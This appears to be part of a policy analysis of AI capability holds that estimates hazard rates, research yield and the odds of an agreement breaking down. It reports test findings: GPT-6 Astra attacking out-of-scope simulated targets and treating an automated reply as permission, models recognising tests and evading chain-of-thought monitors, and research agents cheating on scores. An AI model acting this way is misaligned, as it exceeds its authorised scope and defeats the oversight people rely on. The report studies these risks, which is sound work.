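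Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the higher rating reflects the company's greater uncertainty about its evidence after the incidents. The rating therefore does not show that Opus 5.5 behaves worse than Opus 5.

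If researchers discover during a hold that an old test was unreliable, they should raise their estimate of p for every model that passed it. This corrects for a risk they were already running, so adding the increase again each year would count the same risk several times.

The ratings can't be converted into a hazard rate because a label such as "low" has no agreed probability or period. Suppose it meant a 1 percent chance of catastrophe over a model's whole time in use. The average rate would be about 3 percent a year if the model were used for four months, but 0.5 percent a year if it were used for two years. Labels can also be misstated. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of one system card from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the document.

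### Simulated attacks outside the permitted scope

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI gave the model security work in a simulated environment and recorded whether it attacked software outside the scope of the task. The model ran without the filters that normally block such activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

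AISI then changed the instructions to rule out everything except a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated outside target. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that reply as approval.

These are rates per run in one test, and a different test can rank the models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both results may be correct for their own settings, so treating either as a model's general rate of misbehaviour would be unwise.

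Turning 29.2 percent into a yearly hazard requires knowing how often customers set comparable tasks, how often safeguards miss an attack, and how often a missed attack ends in catastrophe. If customers set 1,000 such tasks a year, safeguards missed 1 in 100 attacks, and 1 in 1,000 missed attacks ended in catastrophe, the hazard would be about 0.3 percent a year. These three inputs are invented, and the hazard is proportional to each.

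The results also concern a different kind of misalignment from the one in the capped model. An attack that appears in almost a third of runs is hardly hidden, and a model that behaves well for years because it is waiting would look quite different in a test. Anthropic traces the incidents involving its own models partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm while pursuing a narrow task. Faults like these create a new chance of harm with every task, so their risk grows with use and isn't capped at a low level. That risk belongs in the estimate of accidents.

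### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when it is being tested. It matters because a model with dangerous goals could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

Suppose a test exposes 90 percent of models with dangerous goals, and safe models always pass. If 10 percent of models are dangerous to begin with, a model that passes has a 1.1 percent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, and the test still exposes 90 percent of the others, that chance is 5.8 percent. Running ten tests instead of one would lower it only to 5.3 percent if the models that recognise one test recognise them all.

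The 2026 findings suggest that this problem is growing. According to the OpenAI summary that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, although the two performed similarly on most alignment tests. In some tests the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The newer model's scores are therefore somewhat weaker evidence of alignment than the older model's similar scores.

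There is less evidence that models use these abilities to hide dangerous goals. OpenAI says its findings on GPT-6 Astra's evasion of monitors came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them. It also says the model broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

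A safe model can also look dangerous if it recognises a test, because it may attack targets it would leave alone if they were real. AISI says simulation awareness is the main limitation of its results for GPT-6 Astra, but its review of the transcripts and earlier incidents suggests that the model could attempt similar attacks outside a simulation.

### What a yearly figure would need

The evidence from 2026 isn't enough to put a yearly figure on the risk from undetected misalignment. It gives good reason to think that new versions can introduce new faults, which counts against treating the whole risk as capped. But it provides very little information about p, because models may recognise tests, and almost none about b, because nobody has confirmed a case of a model acting on a long-hidden goal. A planner could reasonably calculate the risk twice, once with a cap and once with each new version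 adding a new chance of a fault, and see whether the decision about the hold changes.

To support a narrower estimate, a developer would have to publish:

- a probability, with a range, that each model in use has dangerous goals despite passing its tests, along with the period and the kind of harm that the estimate covers;
- the number of new or retrained versions each year, and how much their training and their faults have in common;
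- how often its tests expose models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide dangerous goals, including models that recognise tests;
- how much ordinary use it monitors, how often the monitors miss planted misbehaviour, and what they have found;
- its reasons for expecting a misaligned model to act early or wait, and the chance that an attempt would succeed.

These figures give a rough estimate of the yearly risk of catastrophe from independent versions, which is the number of new versions a year multiplied by the chance that each is dangerous, the chance that a dangerous one acts while in use, and the chance that its attempt ends in catastrophe. Four new versions a year, each in use for one year, with chances of 2, 26 and 20 percent, would add about 0.4 percent a year. If each chance could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.015 to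 11 percent.

Outside reviewers would also need to check the figures against the original data. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any of their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews.

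## Estimating how much risk a year of safety research removes

Accidents, theft, misuse and hidden misalignment all add to the yearly hazard of a hold. Whether a hold is worth that hazard depends on the research yield, m, the fraction of later hazard that a year of research removes. Nobody has measured m, so every estimate of it is a judgment. In the earlier worked example (A = 0.357, with a constant hazard of 3 percent a year), no hold is worthwhile if m is below about 0.08.

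### From a stated belief to a research yield

If t years of research remove a fraction f of the later hazard, then 1 − f = e^(−mt), which gives

m = −ln(1 − f)/t.

Someone who thinks a two-year pause would halve the later hazard is assuming a yield of about 0.35 a year, which means research would remove 29 percent of that hazard in the first year. If they think the pause would remove only a third, the yield is about 0.20 a year, and the first year of research would remove 18 percent.

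People usually state such beliefs as probabilities, which need converting to hazards first. If research lowers the chance of a later catastrophe from p₀ to p₁, the yield is

m = (1/t)·ln[ln(1 − p₀)/ln(1 − p₁)].

For a fall from 30 to 15 percent over two years, this gives 0.39, close to 0.35. The correction matters more when the probability is high. For example, a fall from 90 to 45 percent halves the probability but removes almost three quarters of the hazard.

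The yield also depends on whether the lower probability includes the risk of the pause itself. If the 15 percent covers everything that could go wrong, including two years of holding at 3 percent a year, research must have reduced the other risks more to reach that total, and the yield is 0.62. Using 0.39 in the formulas and adding the hazard of holding would then count that hazard twice.

### What published judgments imply

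One safety researcher, arguing online for a two-year pause, expected it to cut the risk of an AI takeover by about half, or perhaps a third. The pause would start once AI systems could do all the work that safety research requires, and it would stop only advances in general capability. The researcher argued that this would allow much more safety work. People might have two years at that stage instead of a few months, roughly ten times as long, and might spend 70 percent of their effort on safety instead of around 7 percent.

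It seems reasonable to expect that much extra work to help, but the comparison measures the effort put into research, and the halving of the risk is a guess. The researcher also wanted the pause only if AI would otherwise go from automating AI research to far surpassing humans in less than about two and a half years. If progress would be slower than that, a pause adds less to the time available, and the same reduction in risk may not apply.

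The researcher's opponent put the risk of AI causing human extinction at 4 percent and doubted that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. On this view, safety research needs constant contact with advancing technology and its real-world use, which a pause would cut off. An older essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, predicted that a pause would send alignment research into a "winter" in which plausible but false ideas became orthodoxy because no experiments could refute them. The period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 offers some precedent. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose system to study, so they worked mostly on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments.

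A capability hold would avoid part of this problem, because researchers could still experiment on powerful models and people would keep finding new uses for them. But researchers would not see what the next level of capability brings. As the supporter of the two-year pause pointed out, very fast progress also leaves little time to learn from experience, because lessons from one generation of AI may be out of date before anyone can apply them. So the two sides disagree partly about what would happen without a pause.

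A supporter of shorter pauses guessed, with "very low confidence", that a well-run year devoted to safety would lower takeover risk from 40 to 20 percent. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates takeover risk at 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort (Plan E) and 7 percent with ten years of international cooperation and heavy spending on safety (Plan A). This Plan A predates the AI Futures Project's plan of the same name.

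The table converts these judgments into yields, then applies each yield to the worked example.

| Judgment | Period | Implied yield per year | Best length of hold | Total risk at best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause removes a third of later hazard | 2 years | 0.20 | 4.3 years | 24% |
| Pause removes half of later hazard | 2 years | 0.35 | 4.1 years | 19% |
| Pause lowers risk from 40% to 20% | 1 year | 0.83 | 2.8 years | 11% |
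| Greenblatt's Plan A instead of Plan E | 10 years | 0.29 | 4.3 years | 20% |

The best length for a hold varies little with m, while the total risk varies much more. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough to decide how long to hold, as long as it is well above the level at which no hold is worthwhile. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable requires a better estimate.

Greenblatt's figures probably overstate what research alone achieves, because his two plans also differ in how fast AI advances and how well governments cooperate. Gan's fitted yield is equivalent to removing 8.3 percent of later hazard a month, which is higher than any yield in the table, but it also comes from a judgment about outcomes. Few people have published such numbers, and they know one another's arguments, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

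### When returns fall and when they rise

Even if m stays constant, each year of research removes less hazard than the last. Returns could fall faster than that because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, and because several methods may fail for the same reason.

In an exchange about ordinary machine-learning research, one participant guessed that huge amounts of it, done very well at the right time, would lower takeover risk from 50 to 5 percent. The other doubted that so large a reduction was possible, because the methods tend to succeed or fail together. The first participant didn't say how long the reduction would take, so the guess could mean a yield of 1.3 a year over two years or 0.26 a year over ten.

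Suppose today's methods either halve the hazard every year or achieve nothing, and the two possibilities are equally likely. On average, the first year of research then removes 25 percent of the initial hazard, the fifth removes less than 2 percent, and 52 percent remains after five years. A planner who assumed that every year would remove a quarter of the remaining hazard, as the first did, would have expected only 24 percent to remain.

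Others argue that returns could rise, because success may require solving several problems together. Suppose four independent problems each have a 50 percent chance of being solved today, and every five years of research halves the chance that each one stays unsolved. The chance of solving all four is then 6 percent today, 32 percent after five years and 59 percent after ten. The second five years add 27 percentage points, slightly more than the first five.

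The hazard removed still falls, from about 1.6 in the first five years to 0.6 in the second, so this is not by itself a reason to prefer a longer hold. The length of a hold should depend on the hazard removed because the chance of a good outcome is the chance of solving the problems multiplied by the chance of surviving the wait. When the chance of solving the problems is low, even a small absolute gain is a large proportional one. In this example, the first five years are worthwhile only if the held systems carry a hazard below 32 percent a year, and the next five only if it is below 12 percent.

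Returns in hazard terms can rise if research achieves little until it passes some threshold. For example, researchers might need years of conceptual work before they know which experiments to run. Returns might also rise if, during the hold, people became better at the work, for instance by enhancing human intelligence, or governments learned enough to make much better decisions about AI.

Suppose that research in the worked example removes nothing for three years and then has a yield of 0.4. A three-year hold raises the total risk from 30 to 36 percent, but a seven-year hold lowers it to 25 percent. Planners who checked only whether the next year would remove more hazard than it added would wrongly decide against starting. When the returns to research rise over time, planners have to compare the total risk of holds of different lengths, and a government that may lose patience after three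 years might do better not to begin.

The supporter of the one-year pause gave about a 5 percent chance that alignment is hard enough to need a pause of 10 to 30 years. A critic thought the lowest reasonable estimate was about 15 percent, and suggested that help from AI might shorten the pause to 3 to 10 years.

### Whether findings transfer to later systems

Research during a hold reduces later risk only if its findings still apply to the systems built afterwards. If a safety programme had ended just before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, much of its work might no longer have applied. Another change that large could happen. Smaller changes matter too, since a model that can plan over months may fail in ways that a model limited to shorter tasks never does.

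A hold can reduce risk very little if research on current systems transfers poorly to later ones. Suppose half the hazard ahead comes from systems so different that current research does nothing to reduce it. If research shrinks the other half at a yield of 0.2, the best hold in the worked example lasts about 10 months instead of 4.3 years and lowers the total risk only from 30.0 to 29.8 percent.

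Researchers disagree about how to make safety findings transfer to later systems. Some want to study the most capable models available, because these most resemble their successors and because a problem is easier to solve once someone has seen it. Others think work on any particular model is unlikely to apply to much stronger ones, so they would use a hold to look for principles that apply to AI at any level of capability. It is unclear whether such principles can be found. Transfer to every later system matters less if people can hand the work to a trustworthy AI, which would then align its successors.

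### Research by the held systems

The held models could do much of the research themselves, which is probably the main reason to expect a high yield. The best evidence so far comes from an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

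For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on several public tests. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor blocked methods that copied answers from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they held out one more test per fault to see whether the improvement carried over to it.

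In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the original scores and a perfect score. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on the test that the agents had not known about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is encouraging. But those models were still small, and the researchers applied each method afresh to the larger model, so the result is weak evidence that the methods would work on a new design or a much more capable model.

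Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The comparison favours the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, the company's agents outperformed human researchers on another open problem, how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

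In another test, closer to what a hold would require, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score in simulated conversations. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, had closed 72 percent. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on a general capability index, so this is weak evidence that held systems could align far stronger successors.

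These percentages do not measure how much risk the research removes. Closing 85 percent of a gap on tests for deception does not remove 85 percent of the risk from deceptive AI, let alone 85 percent of all later risk. Chen and colleagues note that their results may not extend to research whose success is hard to measure. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their check on general abilities could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points, and the models became worse at following instructions in all ten main experiments.

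If automation speeds up only the measurable work, research may remove much less risk in later years than in the first. Suppose measurable faults account for 30 percent of the later hazard and automated research removes them at a yield of 2, while the other 70 percent shrinks at a yield of 0.1. Research then removes 33 percent of the original hazard in the first year, about 10 percent in the second and less than 5 percent in the fifth.

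Human checking could also limit the pace of safety research. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes an argument that more capable AI would speed up this work only until people could no longer follow it. Developers would then have to slow the AI down until someone understood the results well enough to trust them. If human checking takes a fifth of the original research time, the work can't go more than five times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. A member of the Plan A team thinks alignment might need hundreds to thousands of years of progress at human speed. Fitting even a hundred years into a five-year hold would require a twentyfold speed-up, so checking could take no more than 5 percent of the original time.

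People could check less if they trusted the AI more, but Chen and colleagues found that agents in the August study cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by scoring the same model again to try for a lucky result. None of the methods they reported depended on the cheating. The agents did not try hard to hide what they did, but a misaligned AI researcher that did try hard could make later systems look safer than they are, and its research could then add to future risk.

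The choice between the two slowdown plans also depends partly on how much AI can help with safety research. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's team as favouring Plan S, which stops earlier, to the extent that more capable AI would do little for that research.

### Time and useful effort

In the worked example, a two-year hold would raise the total risk from 30 to 34 percent if researchers learned nothing and all computing power went to customers. This is one reason a member of the Plan A team thinks that the amount of relevant safety work is a better goal than the length of a slowdown, and that a badly run slowdown could leave the world worse off than no slowdown.

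A yield therefore applies only to a particular level of effort. The judgment that a two-year pause would halve the risk assumed that about 70 percent of effort went to safety. If the share were 7 percent and results were proportional to effort, the yield would fall from 0.35 to 0.035, too low to justify any hold in the worked example. Results probably grow more slowly than effort, because researchers duplicate more of one another's work as their numbers increase. If results grow with the square root of effort, the yield at 7 percent is 0.11, and the best hold lasts two and a half years but lowers the total risk by less than one percentage point.

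"A year of pause" can also mean a year's worth of resources, as it does in the guess that a year would lower takeover risk from 40 to 20 percent. A hold that gave only half its resources to safety might need two years to do the same work, which would lower the yield from 0.83 to 0.41 and double the exposure to the held systems. Any estimate of m should therefore account for safety teams' actual share of computing power and staff, and their access to the strongest models.

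Developers can also reduce later hazard without discovering anything new. If none of them has to race, they can agree to use safer designs that need more computing power, such as models that reason in text that people can read. This benefit depends on the agreement lasting after the hold ends. The agreement would lower A all at once, so spreading its effect over the years of the hold as part of m would overstate how productive later years of research are.

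## Choosing the capability level and the length of the hold

Planners have to choose both the capability level and the length of a hold. A higher level probably increases the research yield (m), because more capable systems can do more of the safety research and are more like the systems that come next. It also raises the yearly hazard (h), because a more capable system can do more harm if someone steals it or if it acts on hidden goals.

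The best level depends on how long the hold can last. With no time limit, planners should choose the level with the lowest ratio of h to m. A hold of the best length leaves a total hazard of

(h/m)·[1 + ln(mA/h)],

which rises with that ratio. If the hold may end within a few years, planners should care more about how fast risk falls at the start, which is mA − h a year. A low level can have the better ratio and still reduce risk more slowly, because weak systems are fairly safe to keep for decades but add little to research in any one year.

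### Holding near top-expert level

Plan A raises AI capability for about five years before its main hold at top-expert level. Kokotajlo explains the choice of level in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks developers can probably control AI at this level with fairly ordinary techniques, and that it would still be strong enough to double the economy every year.

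Lifland prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because an international agreement may not last. He argues that developers should use the time it provides to raise capability, as long as they are highly confident that doing so is safe. This would get them more useful work from AI and let them study systems closer to the dangerous level. If the agreement dissolved after three years, Plan A would already have produced a lot of alignment research and better decision-making tools, while Plan S would have produced much less. Lifland still thinks Plan S is better than racing.

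He also guesses that an agreement to halt is more likely to fail, because people would lack the more capable AI that would help them develop technologies to keep an agreement stable. He isn't confident of this, since rapid AI progress can also be destabilizing.

Lifland concedes that the first phase of Plan S is simpler and therefore harder to get wrong, while under Plan A regulators are more likely to cause a catastrophe by letting capability rise too fast. If agreements were very unlikely to fail, he would rate the two plans about equal, with Plan S possibly better. Even then, he would want superintelligence within roughly 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert AI projects would threaten the world in the meantime.

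Kokotajlo's preference depends on the same question. He told 80,000 Hours that evidence of agreements staying stable for decades would be a strong argument for something like Plan S. But if a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese government, he said, he would want something faster than Plan A.

### Holding lower for longer

The version of Plan S that Lifland finds most attractive halts capability growth for at least three to five years, then resumes it at a much slower pace than Plan A. A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, would halt growth for as long as alignment takes, which could be decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes stopping before anyone builds AI that can automate AI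 research.

Their agreement would limit training, because nobody knows exactly which capabilities are dangerous or how much training produces them. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitor any run above 10^22. The ban would have stopped some models near the 2025 frontier, which used four or five times the limit. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computing, so the coalition would also restrict research on them. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to run them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI, so some state hazard would remain.

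The argument for stopping this early is that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align superintelligence, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Scher and colleagues point out that governments go to great lengths to prevent nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They accept that a halt would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors, and creating some openings for authoritarian governments. They also acknowledge that the political will for a halt doesn't exist yet.

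Critics of Plan A object that its safeguards would have to work every time, across years and dozens of companies. One critic doubts that every company would always use the best available techniques, and says that Anthropic and OpenAI have already trained models against their chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. The same mistake would be far more dangerous with a model at top-expert level.

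If thirty companies run such systems, each company's chance of a catastrophic mistake must average 1 in 1,000 a year to keep the total hazard from their mistakes at 3 percent a year. If the average is 1 in 200, the total is 15 percent a year, about twice the level at which a hold stops being worthwhile in the earlier worked example (A = 0.357, m = 0.2).

The same critic doubts that more capable AI would speed up alignment research much, because the tasks AI does well are not the ones that limit it. If the critic is right, holding at a higher capability level adds hazard for little benefit.

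A halt is also easier to describe and enforce. Plan S essentially bars anyone from training a new AI until there is very strong agreement that it's a good idea. Plan A needs regulators to keep telling good safety arguments from bad ones while companies continue developing AI. Another critic thinks this would take much better government than the world seems likely to have, and cites human cloning and, to some extent, nuclear power as technologies that societies did hold back.

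Waiting until AI reaches human level could make stopping harder. By then AI would be extremely profitable, and companies would lobby hard against a halt. Research would also be easier to hide if one person with a capable model could do the work of a team. But people who had lost their jobs to AI might demand a halt, and their demands could outweigh the lobbying.

Some people want far more time than three to five years. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who worked on the scenario favours either a halt of more than 25 years or a variant of Plan A that restricts the supply of computing power and lets algorithms improve slowly. That variant alone might provide 15 to 30 years. Another participant would use the time to raise human intelligence so that smarter people could work on alignment. One of the plan's authors replied that doing this for the whole population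 would almost certainly take more than 30 years. Kokotajlo nevertheless wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

### A short hold near the threshold

A hold of a year or less might not need a treaty. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would take about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months if the United States paused.

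Most of the benefit of a hold near the threshold also comes early. In the worked example, with a yearly hazard of 3 percent, a one-year hold lowers the total risk from 30 to 27.5 percent, a two-year hold to 26 percent, and the best hold, of 4.3 years, to 24 percent. Two years therefore achieve almost three quarters of the possible reduction. A short hold comes close to the stage at which Bostrom expects safety research to be fastest.

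The weakness of this position is that it leaves a 26 percent chance of catastrophe, which is intolerable by most people's standards. Stopping at the last moment would also be hard for developers. They would have to give up assured profits to avoid an uncertain danger, at a time when a rival might take the lead, and they could easily persuade themselves that it was safe to go on.

### How likely an agreement is to fail

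The breakdown of an agreement to hold would cut the planned research short and might start a new race, in which developers would have less time for safety than after a planned end. It would not by itself mean that anyone had lost control of AI.

Lifland puts the chance that an international slowdown dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years at roughly 35 to 40 percent, with a wide margin of error. That is a constant rate of 8.6 to 10.2 percent a year. The Plan A team estimates about 50 percent over the first ten years, or 6.9 percent a year. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the team's ten-year figure as 48 percent, which makes little difference.

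Together, these estimates imply that an agreement becomes more stable if it survives its early years. If 35 to 40 percent of agreements fail in the first five years and half fail within ten, the failure rate in years six to ten is only 3.6 to 5.2 percent a year. Lifland also attributes about half of the five-year risk to impairment. If a hold could continue under an impaired agreement, only dissolution would end it, at a rate of about 4 percent a year.

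A critique of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan, suggests that the rate could be higher. The plan lets the United States and China destroy each other's new AI chips if the agreement fails, but it has no procedure for settling disputes before that point. In one dispute in the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell over the phone. A country that depended less on AI chips might set off the destruction to gain an advantage. A real threat would also be harder to identify than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

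One of the plan's authors replied that the team would welcome a better procedure. He argued that even without one, transparency and the threat of mutual destruction would be a significant improvement on the present situation.

### Two levels compared

The table compares two invented holds, both with A = 0.357. The low hold uses weaker systems, with a sixth of the other's yearly hazard and a quarter of its research yield. Both holds have a constant 7 percent chance of breakdown each year.

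| | Low hold | Near-threshold hold |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard (h) | 0.5% | 3% |
| Research yield (m) | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Best length | 25 years | 4.3 years |
| Total risk at best length | 20% | 24% |
| Chance of lasting that long | 17% | 74% |
| Total risk if the hold ends at year five | 26% | 24.5% |
| Average total risk, allowing for breakdown | 23.9% | 24.9% |

If both holds last as long as planned, the low hold is safer. If both end at year five, the near-threshold hold is safer, because it has removed 63 percent of the hazard still ahead, while the low hold has removed only 22 percent. The low hold needs to last about eight years to match the near-threshold hold's best result, and it has a 57 percent chance of lasting that long.

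The last row averages over every date on which the agreement could fail, on the assumption that the hazard after a breakdown is the same as after a planned end on that date. The low hold is still slightly safer on average, so a high chance of breakdown does not by itself justify holding at a higher level.

Which hold is safer depends on how much research the low hold can produce. If both holds end at year five, the low hold is safer if its yield is above 0.066, a third of the near-threshold hold's yield. If both last as long as planned, a sixth of the near-threshold hold's yield is enough.

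The table also leaves out the danger of advancing from the low level to the higher one. Developers take this step before the research begins under a near-threshold hold, but after research has made it safer under a low hold. If the step has a hazard of about 0.1, both holds have a total risk of 32 percent at year five. The step may be a large part of Plan A's danger. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the most likely way for the plan to fail was for regulators to approve AI they wrongly thought was safe, and that this was most likely to happen early.

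### After a breakdown

Kokotajlo expects that a breakdown would leave the world no worse off than if it had never made a deal, because people would have learned more about AI in the meantime. But a colleague on the Plan A team thinks the overhang of computing power could easily make the total risk higher than with no slowdown. A failed pause could also use up the political support for a better one.

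If the hazard still ahead is 50 percent larger after a breakdown than after a planned end, the average risk rises to 27 percent for the near-threshold hold and 31 percent for the low hold, which is slightly worse than the 30 percent risk with no hold. The near-threshold hold is safer than the low hold if a breakdown raises the hazard ahead by more than about 10 percent.

The danger of a race also shortens the best hold, because every extra year brings another chance of a breakdown. With the same increase of a half, the best length falls from 4.3 to 3.4 years for the near-threshold hold and from 25 to about 4 years for the low hold. The total risk with the low hold is then 29.8 percent, barely lower than with no hold.

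The AI Futures Project has seen something similar in its tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In roughly ten of about 100 games, the United States and China began with an informal agreement to try something like Plan A, and these games went much better on average. But in one recent game, governments restricted computing power without the transparency that Plan A requires. Few people could work with the AI, and AI could not automate the research, so alignment made little progress over several years. A new administration then dropped the restrictions, developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls roughly two games that ended this way.

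Planners can try to make a breakdown of the agreement less dangerous. Plan A would place new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, near the rival's territory. If the agreement failed, each country could destroy its own chips before the other seized them, and both would return to about the computing power they had before the deal. The researcher Tom Davidson suggests restricting new chips instead and letting algorithms improve. Any new race would then start slowly, because chip factories and data centres take years to build. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable, but he objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also wants spare computing power so that developers can use safer designs that run less efficiently.

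Article XV of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require a country leaving the treaty to give up or permanently disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. Other countries could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A country determined to race probably would not comply, but rules like these matter a great deal to a long, low hold because it is much more likely to break down.

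### Covert projects

A covert project can end a hold while the agreement is still in force. A member of the Plan A team estimates a chance of about 20 percent that, within ten years, a covert project overtakes the parties to the agreement or comes close enough to force them to act. That is about 2.2 percent a year. If covert projects and breakdowns of the agreement are independent, the combined chance that one of them ends a hold is about 9 percent a year. The low hold's chance of lasting 25 years then falls from 17 to 10 percent, and the near-threshold hold's chance of lasting 4.3 years falls from 74 to 67 percent.

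The same team member expects slightly worse outcomes from a covert project than from a breakdown, but considers breakdown the bigger risk because it is more likely. The team's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power. Alexander assumes inspectors would miss three times that share.

Kokotajlo sees covert projects as a reason to prefer Plan A, because its open projects keep advancing and can adjust their pace to stay ahead. They can't simply go faster, since the covert project probably steals much of its progress from them. Under Plan S the open projects stop advancing, so a covert one that made any progress would eventually pass them. Someone who helped write the plan imagines a world that has dismantled its chip industry and is still negotiating how to resume development in 2040. Meanwhile, a covert project with 100,000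 chips has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research.

Supporters of a halt answer that under a low hold, the open projects publish less for a covert project to steal, and the covert project starts further from the dangerous level. They add that inspectors would have less to track, because few advanced chips would be left in the world. It is unclear which effect is larger, and the author who imagined the hidden project says it isn't obvious how such a race would end.

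### When to pause during development

Gan asks when developers should pause if they can stop for only a year. The calculation uses the earlier 18-month scenario, with the lab spending its capability research budget on safety during the pause.

There are two reasons to wait. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and knowledge that researchers gain later has less time to go out of date before the final models arrive. Both work against the usual pattern, in which a pause does less good the later it starts. Gan compares four cases:

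| Research yield at the end of development | Safety knowledge retained to the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

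When the yield is constant and all knowledge transfers, pausing at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Waiting makes a noticeable difference only if the yield triples and half the knowledge is lost. Pausing at month 9.2 then leaves a risk of 27 percent, versus 30 percent for pausing at the start. Losing half the knowledge raises the risk far more than choosing the wrong month.

Capability rises slowly at first in this scenario, so even by month 9.2 it has covered only about 18 percent of the distance to top-expert level, according to Gan's formula for full-speed development. Even the case that most favours waiting therefore supports pausing well below that level. However, the pause lasts only a year, and a scenario with a smaller share of its danger in the final months could give a different date.

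A risk ceiling, which caps the hazard a developer may run in any month, narrows the choice further. A pause must start before the hazard passes the ceiling, and researchers must learn enough during it to keep later models under the ceiling. In the case where the yield triples and half the knowledge is lost, Gan finds that no 12-month pause satisfies a ceiling of 0.0492 a month. With a ceiling of 0.15, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 qualify. Earlier ones produce too little lasting knowledge, and later ones start after the hazard has passed the ceiling. The best permitted pause, at month 13.5, lowers the total risk by 43.2 points. An immediate pause would lower it more if there were no ceiling, so a monthly limit can rule out the pause that would reduce total risk the most.

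### What the plan's authors expect

One member of the Plan A team has estimated the chance of a "great future" under three regimes:

| Regime | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Plan A, carried out well over ten years | 95% |
| Ten-year slowdown through crude limits on computing power | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

The crude slowdown has no exemption for safety research, because regulators cannot tell it apart from capability research. On these figures, the crude slowdown adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a great future and running it well adds another 45, so running a slowdown well matters more than having one at all. If every outcome other than a great future counted as a catastrophe, the crude slowdown would remove 57 percent of the total hazard and the well-run slowdown would remove 97 percent.

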